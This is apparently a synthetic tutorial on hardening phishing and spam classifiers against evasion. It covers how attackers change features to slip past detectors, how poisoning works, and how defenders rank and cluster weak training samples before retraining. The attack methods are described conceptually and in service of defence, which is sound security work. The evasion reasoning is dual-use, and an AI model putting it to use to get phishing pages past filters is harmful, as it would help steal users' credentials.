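# Identifying weak training samples to harden classifiers against evasion

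## How trained detectors are evaded, and what makes a training sample weak

Email providers, browser makers and social networks filter out spam, phishing and fake accounts with detectors, which are programs trained on labelled examples to sort items into malicious and harmless. Phishing pages and messages imitate a trusted organisation to collect passwords or card numbers. Attackers change such pages until the detector lets them through, which is called evasion. Defenders can make evasion harder by finding the training examples that give attackers the easiest way past the detector and dealing with them before training it again.

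Evasion is about as old as trained spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first research on it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could fool a simple filter and leave the message readable. Spammers were misspelling words that filters associated with spam and adding words common in ordinary mail. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added noise much like that in CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles websites use to block bots.

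### From a web page to a verdict

A detector classifies a web page using a fixed list of numbers, called features, that software extracts from the page. The UCI Phishing Websites dataset, a widely used public collection, has 11,055 sites with 30 features each. A feature is −1 if it points to phishing, +1 if it points to a legitimate site and 0 if it points to neither. The example here is a page that imitates a bank's login screen, described by five such features, with values and weights invented for illustration.

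| Feature | What it records | This page | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | whether a trusted issuer vouches for the site's encryption certificate | −1 | 4 |
| Links | whether the links on the page lead to its own domain | −1 | 3 |
| Form handler | where the login form sends what visitors type | +1 | 2 |
| Domain age | how long ago someone registered the domain | −1 | 1 |
| Traffic | how many visitors the site has | −1 | 1 |

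The simplest detectors multiply each value by its weight and add up the results. Here the sum is −4 − 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = −7, so a detector that passes only pages scoring above zero blocks this one. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues write the sum as g(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b a constant (zero in the example). They give high scores to malicious items instead, but the arithmetic is the same.

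During training, an algorithm goes through the labelled examples and adjusts the weights until as many phishing pages as possible score below zero and as many legitimate pages as possible score above it. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary. For a weighted sum of two features, the boundary is a straight line. More complicated models, such as those that combine many decision trees, have more irregular boundaries.

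This works well on pages held back from training. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, trained four kinds of model on the UCI data, and the models classified between 92.7% and 96.5% of test pages correctly. But nobody had altered those pages in response to the detector. Suppose the owner of the false bank page obtains a valid certificate, which some issuers provide free. The certificate feature changes from −1 to +1, the score rises from −7 to +1, and the page passes even though it still steals passwords.

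Allagan and colleagues measure the effort of each change by how long it takes. They assign one unit to something the operator of a phishing campaign can do within a day, and four units to something that needs weeks of outside accumulation, such as building up traffic. On their scale, changing a certificate, link or form feature from −1 to +1 takes 2 units, and doing the same for domain age or traffic takes 8. Evasion cost is the least effort, on a stated measure, that turns a detected attack sample (a malicious item in the form in which the detector handles it) into one that passes, so the false bank page has an evasion cost of 2. A score of +1 is only just over the boundary, though, and Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can catch such a sample by shifting the threshold a little. An attacker who wants a margin of safety has to change more.

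### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

Evasion alters the item and leaves the detector unchanged, whereas poisoning alters the detector by attacking its training data. Shirazi, Bezawada and colleagues (2019) illustrate both with an email service in *Adversarial Sampling Attacks Against Phishing Detection*. A phisher can evade the spam filter by misspelling words. Many services also let users overrule the filter and then retrain it on their corrections, so a phisher with an account can poison it by marking correctly caught spam as non-spam.

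An attacker can poison training data without using false labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a 2008 attack on spam filters that used spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages began to block legitimate email. False labels planted by attackers matter more here because they, along with ordinary mistakes, are a source of label noise, the general name for wrong labels in training data.

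Attackers also differ in what they know. The taxonomy calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything: the training data, the type of model and its settings. Such an attacker would see the weight of 4 on the certificate and start there. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, typically of the features but not the weights. Biggio and colleagues showed that this attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute detector on it, and use the substitute to work out the changes. A black-box attacker can only submit items and look at the answers, but the recent methods that Vassilev and colleagues review typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Biggio and Roli add that no attacker is completely ignorant. Anyone who attacks a phishing detector knows what it is for and can guess roughly what kinds of features it uses.

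Defenders usually test against the white-box attacker because that gives the worst case, but actual attackers may be much less sophisticated. The taxonomy describes a study of a commercial phishing detector that examines images of web pages and sends doubtful cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to evade it, using crude methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The sample leaves out every page that the detector confidently accepted as legitimate, so it cannot show how common evasion was or what the most successful attackers did. The study still suggests that it is worth defending against simple, obvious changes.

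### Feature space and problem space

The five numbers in the table are a point in feature space. The page itself, with its HTML, images and server, belongs to problem space. Software can compute the features from the page, but in general nobody can compute a page from a list of features, as Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The attacker therefore has to find a change to the page that is technically possible, keeps the page working, looks plausible to a person who inspects it, and survives any automatic clean-up before the page reaches the detector. Meeting these conditions often changes other features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, and they can raise or lower the score. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) reports a problem-space test on phishing pages with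 altered HTML but the same appearance and function. The detector held up overall, but its performance dropped measurably on one of the two collections of altered pages.

Most published measurements on phishing detectors work in feature space, changing the numbers computed from a page instead of the page itself, because rebuilding thousands of pages is much harder. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real page can evade a detector only if an evasion exists in feature space, but that an evasion in feature space does not guarantee that such a page exists. If a thorough search of the permitted feature changes finds no evasion, then no real page can evade the detector through those changes, though attackers may be able to make changes that the search left out. If the search does find an evasion, it may consist of feature values that no working page could produce. Shirazi and colleagues reduce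 this risk by using only values found in real phishing pages, though a combination of those values can still be impossible to build.

### Adversarial retraining

In adversarial retraining, the defender takes an attack sample, called the seed, and makes copies of it altered as an attacker might alter them (adversarial variants). The defender labels every copy as malicious and trains the detector again with the copies added. For the false bank page, the copies would include some with valid certificates. A valid certificate would then separate phishing from legitimate sites less well, so the training algorithm would tend to lower its weight and rely more on the other features. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, call the general method, adversarial training, the most common defence applied during training. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it usually lowers accuracy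 on unaltered items and takes a good deal of computing. They also note that researchers have repeatedly published defences against evasion that later failed against stronger attacks, so success against the variants used in retraining is weak evidence that a detector will resist other attacks.

### Two kinds of weak sample

A weak sample is a training example that an attacker can easily alter to evade the detector. The false bank page qualifies because it is so easy to disguise. Its label is correct, and it shows what phishing looks like just before the detector stops recognizing it, so the usual treatment is to keep it rather than delete it, and to add altered copies, all labelled as phishing.

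Suppose the training data contain a second copy of the same fake login page, labelled legitimate by accident or on purpose. Even undisguised, this copy shifts the decision boundary so that similar pages score as more legitimate than they should. Xiong and colleagues surveyed 77 papers on how training data affect resistance to evasion and list mislabelling among the properties that matter, although most of the experiments they reviewed used images rather than emails or web pages. Making altered copies of this page under its recorded label would multiply the error. The defender should correct the label, or remove the page if the correct label can't be determined.

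So a defender should add copies of only one of these two weak samples, but they can be hard to tell apart. A user might report a real bank's page as phishing by mistake. Nearly all the page's features match those of a legitimate site, so if the detector flags it at all, it does so by a narrow margin that a tiny change can erase. If attack samples are ranked by how little they must change to evade the detector, this page sits near the top, right beside the false bank page. A defender who retrains on copies of everything at the top will train the detector to block real banks' pages.

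Another difference is that a wrong label is wrong whichever detector is trained on it, while a disguise that is easy against one detector may be hard against another. A second detector might give the certificate, links and form handler a weight of 1 each, and domain age and traffic a weight of 4 each. The same false bank page then scores −9, and a valid certificate and a full set of respectable links raise it only to −5. Getting over the boundary now takes at least 10 units of effort, including weeks of work on the domain's age or traffic, compared with 2 for the first detector. The vulnerability level, the formal measure of Shirazi and colleagues, also depends on the detector, since it counts the features that must change before that detector passes the page.

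Allagan and colleagues observed the same thing. They limited their models to eight features, most of them slow to change, and ruled out any change that would make the slow features look fully legitimate. They then searched for the cheapest evasion of 300 phishing pages that all four models had caught. Against logistic regression, a model built on a weighted sum like the one above, every page had an evasion. Against the three models that combine many decision trees, 17% to 19% of the pages had none within the budget, so some pages were weak for one detector but not for another.

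With all 30 features available, the median evasion cost was 2 for every model, and every page could be made to evade detection. The choice of features made more difference than the choice of model, so a better model should not be assumed to prevent evasion. The exact figures deserve some caution because the UCI data date from 2012 and lack signals that current detectors use, such as visual similarity to known brands. The authors say the figures need checking on newer data.

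### The order of work

The defender first measures how much each attack sample must be altered to evade the detector in use. The defender then groups the samples, since those that need little alteration may share the same few features, and a group is easier to examine than thousands of separate cases. Next, the defender checks the labels, which must happen before any sample is copied, as the misreported bank page illustrates. Only then can the defender decide whether to correct each sample or group, remove it, change how much it counts in training, or keep it and make variants. Finally, the defender retrains the detector and tests it with attack samples and alterations that were not used in training.

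After retraining, the test has to measure again how hard it is to evade the detector, because a page that was hard to disguise from the old detector may be easy to disguise from the new one.

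## Measuring how cheaply each attack sample can be disguised

To measure how cheaply an attacker can disguise a sample, a defender has to decide which changes the attacker can make, what each change costs, and what score counts as passing. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, combine these decisions in one definition of evasion cost. For an attack sample x,

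c*(x) = min C(x, x′),

where the minimum runs over every version x′ that the attacker can reach from x by permitted changes and that the detector passes. C(x, x′) is the cost of getting from x to x′. Kulynych and colleagues build it up from single steps, such as one extra reply posted by a Twitter account. Each step has its own cost, and a longer alteration costs the sum of its steps. If several routes lead to the same version, the cheapest one counts. A sample that no permitted route can disguise has no finite evasion cost.

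Because c* is a minimum, excluding a change from those the attacker is assumed able to make can only raise c* or leave it the same. A defender who forgets that phishers can buy old domains will therefore think some pages are harder to disguise than they are.

### Counting changed features

In their 2019 phishing study, Shirazi and colleagues let the attacker change up to four features of a page, but each new value must be one that some phishing page in the data already has. The attacker has gray-box knowledge and can submit as many altered pages as needed to see whether they pass.

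For each phishing page that the detector catches, the program picks a set of features and looks up every value those features take among the phishing pages. It makes one copy of the page for each combination of those values and submits all the copies to the detector. For every copy that the detector misses, it computes the Euclidean distance from the original, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On the UCI data, moving one feature from −1 to +1 gives a distance of 2, and moving two features that far gives √8, or about 2.83.

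Each disguise is then described by a pair (l, d), where l is the number of changed features and d is the distance. If changing three features by a distance of 2.7 gets a page through, the page is vulnerable at level 3 with a distance of 2.7. Shirazi and colleagues use both numbers because they assume larger changes are more likely to alter how the page looks or works in ways visitors notice. The assumption is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it on visitors. A page may also have several pairs, such as one large change and two small ones, where neither has both fewer changed features and a shorter distance. The vulnerability level is the smallest l at which any disguise works, reported with the shortest distance found at that l.

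The study used four public datasets. Most of their phishing pages came from PhishTank, a public list of reported phishing sites, and most of the legitimate ones from Alexa's list of popular sites. On each dataset the researchers compared six classifiers, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. They kept the classifier with the best F1 score, which combines the share of phishing pages caught with the share of flagged pages that are actually phishing. The best classifier was always either gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, or a random forest, which trains the trees separately and combines their predictions.

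| Dataset | What the features describe | Sites | Features | Classifier | Phishing pages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1 | domain name | 2,210 | 7 | gradient boosting | 96.18% |
| DS-2 (UCI, 2012) | address, page code, domain | 11,055 | 30 | random forest | 94.25% |
| DS-3 (2014) | page code, outside services | 1,250 | 9 | gradient boosting | 87.23% |
| DS-4 (2018) | address, page code | 10,000 | 48 | random forest | 97.85% |

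The sizes come from the paper's summary table. The paper's text differs slightly, listing eight features for DS-1, swapping the numbers of phishing and legitimate sites in DS-2, and listing ten features and 1,352 sites for DS-3.

The researchers set aside 200 phishing pages from each dataset, trained the chosen classifier on the rest of the data and tried to disguise the 200 pages. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. On DS-1, fewer than 4% of the pages evaded the classifier unaltered, more than 20% did with one feature changed, and almost all did with two. On DS-3, 12% evaded it unaltered and 65% with one change. With four changes, all or almost all the pages evaded it on every dataset.

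The figures for a single change don't quite match. An evasion rate of 65% would mean that 35% of the pages were still caught, but the paper's conclusion gives a detection rate of between 45% and 79% after one change. The pages that passed unaltered are ordinary misses, so a defender ranking detected samples should leave them out.

A page counts as disguised if any one of its copies passes. There are 27,405 ways to choose four of the 30 UCI features, and if each feature has three possible values, each choice gives up to 81 copies, for a total of up to about 2.2 million. An attacker who can submit only a few hundred pages might find none of the copies that pass. The result for four changes therefore shows what an attacker could do with unlimited attempts, rather than what a typical phisher achieves.

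Shirazi and colleagues also report the average distance. On DS-1 it was 0.95 for disguises that changed one feature and 3.93 for those that changed four. If every feature had moved by the same amount, four changes would only have doubled the distance, because √4 = 2. The distance roughly quadrupled, so the individual changes must have been larger too. Part of the increase may come from the length of the domain name, a DS-1 feature that can change by much more than a yes-or-no feature. Including this feature is awkward because Shirazi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls everything about the page except its domain name, yet the search procedure does not rule out changing the name's length.

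### Few changes or cheap changes

The disguise that changes the fewest features may not take the least effort. Suppose a detector checks a page for four warning signs, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent: a newly registered domain (a), almost no visitors (b), a login form that sends data to another site (c) and a pop-up window (d). It scores the page as 2a + 1.5b + c + 0.5d − 2 and flags it if the score is above 0. Removing a or b takes time and counts as 5 units of effort, while removing c or d is a quick edit that counts as 1.

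| Page | a, b, c, d | Score | Fewest changes | Cheapest disguise | Evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | remove a or b | 5 |
| Q | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1 | remove c and d | 2 |
| R | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | remove a and c | 6 |

Page P has only warning signs a and b, which each take 5 units to remove. Removing a lowers its score to −0.5, and removing b lowers it to 0, which also passes. Page Q also passes with one change, since removing a lowers its score to −0.5. But removing c and d lowers it to 0 and takes only 2 units instead of 5. Page R needs at least two changes, because its score is still 1 without a. Removing a and c lowers it to 0 and takes 6 units. Removing a and b also works but takes 10, and removing b, c and d takes 7.

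P and Q therefore have the same vulnerability level, although P costs two and a half times as much to disguise. Euclidean distance doesn't separate them either. When every feature is 0 or 1, changing l features always gives a distance of √l, so P and Q both get the pair (1, 1). Q's lower-cost disguise gets (2, 1.41), which makes it look worse than Q's higher-cost disguise.

Counting features is good enough if they all take about the same effort to change. Otherwise, the defender needs an estimate of the effort for each. For example, Allagan and colleagues' estimates for a certificate and for domain age differ enough to reorder a list of samples. Rough classes such as "hours" and "weeks" would be enough to put Q ahead of P. Some researchers estimate the effort from how spammers behave.

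### Finding the cheapest disguise

A program can check all 16 versions of a page that has four yes-or-no features, but with dozens of features it has to skip most versions. To do this, Kulynych and colleagues use A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. A* relies on a quick estimate of the remaining distance that is never too high.

In the example, such an estimate comes from the most efficient change, removing c, which lowers the score by 1 for 1 unit of cost. Getting rid of a score of 1.5 must therefore cost at least 1.5. For page Q, the program first lists the single changes. Removing a is enough for the page to pass, at a total cost of 5. Removing c costs 1 and leaves a score of 0.5, so any disguise that begins this way costs at least 1.5. Removing d also costs 1 but leaves a score of 1, so the total will be at least 2. The program continues from the version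 with the lowest estimated total, the one without c, and removes d as well. The page then passes at a total cost of 2. Nothing else on the list can lead to a total below 2, so the search ends with proof that 2 is the minimum.

Kulynych and colleagues tried this on a detector of automated Twitter accounts. They trained a logistic regression on 1,160 accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers and tested it on 129 others. It classified 88% of the test accounts correctly and flagged 41 as bots. They divided each numerical feature, such as the number of replies, into 20 ranges and counted a move to a neighbouring range as one change. On average, a flagged account needed 2.2 changes to pass as human and 3.9 to make the detector at least 75% confident that it was human. These numbers can't be compared directly with vulnerability levels, because moving one feature by three ranges counts as three changes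 in this study but as one in the phishing study.

Exact search can be slow, but an approximate search may be enough. When the researchers multiplied the estimate of remaining cost by five, the search ran about a thousand times faster. In theory, the disguises it found could cost up to five times the minimum, but for attackers who only wanted to cross the boundary, every one still had the minimum cost.

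### Cheaper stand-ins for evasion cost

A defender with millions of samples may prefer a measure that needs no search. The detector's confidence is the easiest to get, because the detector computes it anyway. Logistic regression turns a score s into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−s), which would be 82% for P and Q and 95% for R. Sorting by confidence correctly puts R last but can't separate P from Q. If the weight of b were 1.4 instead of 1.5, P's score would fall to 1.4 and P would wrongly rank as weaker than Q, although its disguise cost would still be 5.

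Distance to the boundary sounds more precise. For a detector based on a weighted sum, Kulynych and colleagues give it as

r(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*,

where ‖w‖* measures the overall size of the weights in a way that depends on how the defender measures distance. For Euclidean distance it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, here √7.5 or about 2.74, so P and Q are both 0.55 from the boundary and R is 1.10 from it. The divisor is the same for every sample. With this kind of detector, distance to the boundary therefore gives exactly the same ranking as confidence, including the same mistakes.

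Including the features' costs in the formula helps less than one might expect. The divisor becomes the largest ratio of weight to cost, which is 1 for feature c, and the distances become the estimates used in the search. These are 1.5 for P, 1.5 for Q and 3 for R, while the true costs are 5, 2 and 6. P's estimate is so low because the formula allows the attacker to remove c from a page that doesn't have it. On the Twitter accounts, the distance that ignored such limits on the attacker's changes was up to 26 times lower than the true cost, and up to 486 times lower for attackers who wanted the detector to be 75% confident. This distance is useful as a minimum cost, but it can rank samples wrongly when they differ in which low-cost changes are available.

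Confidence and distance can also diverge when the boundary is curved, because the score may change quickly near one sample and slowly near another. Raina and Gales (2023) studied this with image classifiers in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*. They measured the smallest change to an image's pixels that would alter the verdict and called images that needed very little change attackable. They then trained small neural networks to predict which images would be attackable for an unseen classifier. These networks predicted this better than a ranking by confidence did, and Raina and Gales concluded that a model's uncertainty is an inadequate substitute for distance to its boundary.

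*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) measures the disagreement by fitting a curve to how much change is normally needed to fool the classifier at each level of confidence. It then looks for images that need much less or much more change than the curve predicts. The same comparison could find phishing pages that the detector flags with high confidence but that an attacker can disguise with little change. Both studies used images, where an attacker can adjust thousands of pixels slightly. Phishing features are fewer and often have only two or three values, so confidence may be a better or worse guide to how easily a page can be disguised.

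Kulynych and colleagues estimate the distance to a smoothly curved boundary by dividing the score by how steeply it changes at the sample. This estimate can be too high, so the search is no longer guaranteed to find the cheapest disguise, although it did every time in their one test. The estimate doesn't work for the tree-based classifiers in the phishing study, because their scores stay flat until a feature crosses a threshold and then jump. The defender instead has to search by changing features and resubmitting the page.

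Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, looked for a warning sign in the trained model. They studied support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, which score an email by its similarity to certain training emails called support vectors. Similarity to spam raises the score, and similarity to legitimate mail lowers it. A setting called γ controls how fast similarity fades with distance. For each support vector, they measured the distance to the nearest support vector of the other class, which is related to the margin, or gap, between the classes. They then calculated the share of these distances that were at most 2/√γ. A high share means that spam and legitimate examples lie close together relative to how far their influence extends.

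They tested the idea on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, by gradually altering spam in the direction that lowered its score fastest.

| γ | Accuracy | Spam support vectors close to legitimate ones | Spam that passed within 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.3% | 100% | 41.8% |
| 10 | 92.9% | 94.6% | 38.8% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 89.4% | 34.6% |
| 50 | 92.1% | 64.6% | 18.8% |
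| 100 | 91.4% | 41.7% | 13.3% |

The share of close support vectors fell along with the attack's success, while accuracy stayed within two percentage points. A defender could use this share to choose between settings before simulating any attack. But it is a single number for the whole detector, so it can't rank individual samples.

It has a weakness even for comparing detectors, because the attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with how much a sample must change to evade detection. When γ is large, the score is almost flat in the space between the classes, and a search that follows its slope gets stuck or goes the wrong way. In Han and Rubinstein's tests on handwritten digits, the standard attack succeeded on about 24% of the digits at γ = 0.5. A search that followed the ratio of the two highest class scores succeeded on all of them, with about the same average amount of change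 as the standard attack's successes, so the standard attack had failed on digits that were easy to disguise. The improved search doesn't work with only two classes, so it can't be used to check how much of the apparent gain on Spambase is real.

### When the measured cost is wrong

The units used for each feature can change how disguises rank by distance. In Euclidean distance, shortening a web address by 40 characters counts as a change of 40, while adding a certificate counts as a change of 1. If the defender records length in hundreds of characters, the first change becomes 0.4 and the order reverses, although the pages and the work involved are the same. Shirazi and colleagues found that disguises for DS-4 covered larger distances than those for the other datasets, especially with three or four changes, and concluded that DS-4 was more robust. But DS-4 includes address length among its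 48 features, and the paper describes no step that puts features on a common scale, so the larger distances may partly reflect the units.

Dividing each feature into ranges, as in the Twitter study, puts the features on a common scale, but moving up one range can take different amounts of effort for different features. Moving an account into the next age range can take months, while posting enough replies to reach the next range may take an afternoon. The ranking reflects the attacker's effort only if the defender converts each change into time or money.

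The formula for distance also affects which changes an attack makes and how large they appear. Concone, Gaglio and colleagues explain in *AdverSPAM* that minimizing Euclidean distance tends to produce many small changes, while minimizing the number of changed features concentrates the change in a few. They compared their own method for altering spam accounts with an older one that shifts every feature by the same amount. The older method altered the accounts about three times as much by Euclidean distance (averaging 2.0 to 2.8, against 0.7 to 0.8), but less by the largest change to any one feature (around 0.4, against 0.7).

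A search can also find disguises that nobody could build, which makes attack samples seem easier to disguise than they are. Features of a social media account often depend on the same underlying data. Concone and colleagues point out that when a spammer deletes a message containing a link, several features change at once. A search that lowers only the share of messages with links may therefore describe an account that can't exist.

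Kulynych and colleagues left three features out of their Twitter detector, including the ratio of followers to friends, because they couldn't recalculate them without the original tweets. But as they describe it, their search changes only one feature at each step, so it could add an app to an account's list of used apps without increasing the number of apps. To avoid such inconsistencies, the defender has to recalculate every dependent feature after each change, or test the disguise on a real page or account.

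An incomplete search can cause the opposite error by missing the easiest disguise and finding only a harder one, or none. A random search on the Twitter accounts found disguises that took up to 11 times the minimum effort. The phishing study chose its combinations of features at random and only allowed values already seen in phishing pages, so some of its pages may be easier to disguise than it reports. If a sample appears hard to disguise, a defender should check how thorough the search was before treating it as safe.

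If an attack overestimated the effort needed to disguise every sample by the same factor, the ranking would not change. Raina and Gales found that different attacks on image classifiers ranked the images almost identically, which suggests that a fairly weak attack can sometimes produce a good ranking. But all the attacks they compared use the gradient of the model's score. A random search through phishing features may happen to find an easy disguise for one page and miss an equally easy one for another, which could distort the ranking.

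For each sample, the defender can record a lower bound from the distance formula and the cost of the cheapest disguise found so far. The true cost lies between them. The range is 1.5 to 2 for page Q and 3 to 6 for R, so Q must be cheaper to disguise than R even if neither search is complete. P's range is 1.5 to 5, which overlaps with both. Only samples with overlapping ranges need a more thorough search, and only if their order matters. The lower bound is valid only if the list of permitted changes is complete and their costs are right.

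The ranking also depends on the detector. Kulynych and colleagues tested the cheapest disguises they had found against logistic regression on four other models trained on the same accounts. The disguises worked 73% and 74% of the time on a support vector machine and a gradient-boosted model, but only 38% and 49% of the time on two neural networks. When the disguises were strong enough to make the original detector 75% confident in the wrong label, between 84% and 100% of them worked on the other models. The cheapest disguises often exploit a quirk of one model. When one fails on another detector, a different change might still work there just as cheaply, so the defender has to repeat the search on each detector.

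This also weakens the comparison between datasets in the phishing study, which used gradient boosting on two of them and random forests on the other two. A difference in the average difficulty of disguising a sample could come from the data, the features or the classifier. A defender who expects to replace the detector may find it more useful to look for samples that are weak against several models. Raina and Gales call an image universally attackable if it is easy to disguise from every model in a chosen group. Fewer images are universally attackable than are attackable for any single model, and the number can only fall as the group grows.

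## Grouping attack samples to find the ones that evade most cheaply

Ranking individual samples by how easily they evade detection is precise, but the ranking doesn't show which samples are near-identical, so the top 200 pages may all be copies of one fake login page. Each page also needs its own search, which can mean submitting thousands of altered copies to the detector. A defender can instead group the detected attack samples into clusters with similar features and run the search on a few samples from each. With 10,000 phishing pages in 20 clusters, testing 30 pages per cluster takes 600 searches instead of 10,000.

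Clusters also help the defender see what the weak pages have in common. If most of them sit on old domains that phishers have hijacked, then domain age already counts in the phishers' favour, and the only changes left to make are quick edits. The defender then knows which kind of page to collect more of, which is useful because collection is slow. Shirazi, Muramudalige and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Autoencoder Data Synthesis for Enhancing Machine Learning-based Phishing Detection Algorithms*, point out that public lists of phishing sites provide only links. Someone still has to visit each site and extract its features.

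Grouping attack samples saves work only if some clusters are easier to disguise than others. In *Directed adversarial sampling attacks on phishing detection*, Shirazi, Bezawada and colleagues (2021) altered feature values directly, as in the group's 2019 study. According to the abstract, they clustered phishing samples from public datasets and found that some clusters were more likely than others to show "higher vulnerability levels". A higher level evidently means easier to disguise here, whereas in the 2019 study the easier pages had the lower level. The abstract presents clustering as a way for an attacker to choose the samples that are easiest to disguise, but a defender can use the same clusters to decide which pages to deal with first.

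The 2021 abstract suggests using the finding to refine the dataset and to build models that compensate for weak samples, but it reports no retraining experiment. Shirazi and colleagues add retraining as a new step in their 2023 paper, where they say that an earlier study of theirs, which also manipulated features, offered no protection against evasion. The 2021 abstract supports grouping samples, but it gives no cluster sizes or evasion rates, so a defender can't tell from it how large a difference to expect.

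### Forming the clusters

The defender begins by putting the features on a common scale. Biggio, Ariu and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, grouped malicious programs by their web traffic, using six features such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses requested. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. The usual formula is

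x′ = (x − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the smallest and largest values of that feature in the data. If web addresses range from 20 to 220 characters, a difference of 40 characters becomes 0.2, while a difference in a yes-or-no feature stays at 1. A single address of 4,020 characters would shrink the 0.2 to 0.01, so it makes sense to cap extreme values first.

The defender next chooses a distance to measure how similar samples are. Euclidean distance suits numerical features, and for yes-or-no features the defender can count how many differ. But pages with similar features may take very different amounts of effort to disguise. In the earlier example with four warning signs, page R (1, 1, 1, 1) differs from page Q (1, 0, 1, 1) in one feature and from page P (1, 1, 0, 0) in two. Counting differences therefore groups R with Q, although R takes 6 units of effort to disguise and Q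 only 2. P, which takes 5, would be a better match.

Weighting each difference by the effort of changing that feature fixes this. R and Q differ in the number of visitors, which takes 5 units of effort to change, so they are now 5 apart. R and P differ by two quick edits, so they are only 2 apart, and R is now grouped with P. An example with three invented pages is weak evidence, but it shows why a defender might give more weight to features that are slow to change, then check whether the resulting clusters differ in how much effort evasion takes.

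K-means and single linkage are two common clustering methods. K-means starts with k provisional centres, assigns every sample to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Single linkage starts with every sample as its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until the gap between them exceeds a cutoff. It measures the gap by the closest pair of samples, one from each cluster. Samples with little in common can therefore end up in the same cluster if a chain of intermediate samples connects them.

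The defender also has to choose k or the cutoff. Too few clusters mix weak and strong samples, while too many leave too few samples in each to estimate a rate. For their malware, Biggio and colleagues tried every number of clusters from 2 to 25 and chose the one with the lowest Davies–Bouldin index, which was about nine. The index is

DB = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ (sᵢ + sⱼ) / dᵢⱼ,

where sᵢ is the average distance of cluster i's samples from its centre, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of clusters i and j, and j is any cluster other than i. A low value means compact clusters that lie far apart.

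Compact clusters are not necessarily useful for finding weak samples, because the index doesn't measure evasion cost. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) split their malware into two halves, chose the cutoff whose clusters best matched known malware families in one half, and used it on the other. A defender could similarly measure evasion costs for some samples in one half, choose the clustering that best separates low costs from high ones, and check it on the other half. Without that check, the chosen clustering may have separated the tested samples only by luck.

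Once the clusters are settled, the defender tests samples from each one. These should be drawn at random, since the samples nearest the centre may be unusually typical, and the search should be equally thorough in every cluster. Small tests give only a rough estimate of a cluster's evasion rate. If 12 of 30 pages from one large cluster evade within budget, and 18 of 30 from another, the difference could be due to chance. Two clusters with the same true rate of 50% would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time.

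### Ranking by rate or by number

Suppose 100 detected phishing pages fall into three clusters. The defender calls a page an easy evader if an attacker can disguise it within a fixed budget.

| Cluster | Pages | Share that evade within budget | Cheap evaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| B | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| C | 10 | 90% | 9 |

C has the highest proportion of pages that are easy to disguise, but B has 21 of the 36 such pages. If one remedy works for a whole cluster, such as collecting more pages of that kind or adding a feature that exposes them, the defender should start with B. If an analyst has to examine pages one at a time and has time for only ten, C is the better choice, because it will yield nine easily disguised pages, while ten random pages from B would yield about seven. Treating all of A would spend most of the effort on 54 pages that are not easy to disguise.

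The number of training samples that evade easily is also a poor predictor of what attackers will do next, because an attacker who can choose what to send needs only one kind of page that is easy to disguise. Once the defender has dealt with B, attackers could switch to pages like those in C, so a small cluster with a high rate still needs attention.

In practice the defender would have to estimate these numbers by testing. Testing ten pages from each cluster covers all of C but only a sixth of A. If A held 12 cheap evaders instead of 6, a random test of ten pages would still find at most one of them about 35% of the time. The defender would then rank A below C, even though A holds more cheap evaders. Extra tests are therefore most useful in large clusters with low rates, where a small error in the rate changes the estimated number a lot.

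### Clusters that mislead

Pages that imitate the same brand often share much of their code, so they may form a cluster even if they don't share a weakness. Shirazi's 2021 dissertation, *Phishing detection using machine learning*, lists over-representation of some targets as a source of bias in phishing datasets. Clusters can also follow individual campaigns. DeBarr's 2013 dissertation, *Spam, Phishing, and Fraud Detection Using Random Projections*, shows a phishing campaign as the typical example of one cluster. If a cluster consists of 50 near-copies from one campaign, testing 30 of them is little more useful than testing one. The defender should merge near-copies before clustering and record how many there were.

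Collection dates can have the same effect. Shirazi and colleagues observe that some features become obsolete as time passes or new attacks appear, so pages from different years may fall into different clusters because web design or the way the features work has changed. To check for this, the defender can compare pages with the same brand and year that fell into different clusters. Suppose 80% of the pages in one cluster evade within budget and nearly all of them imitate one bank. If pages imitating that bank evade just as often in the other clusters, the cluster adds nothing to what the brand already predicts. If only 20% of that bank's pages in the other clusters evade, the cluster probably reflects some other difference, and the defender can look for the features responsible.

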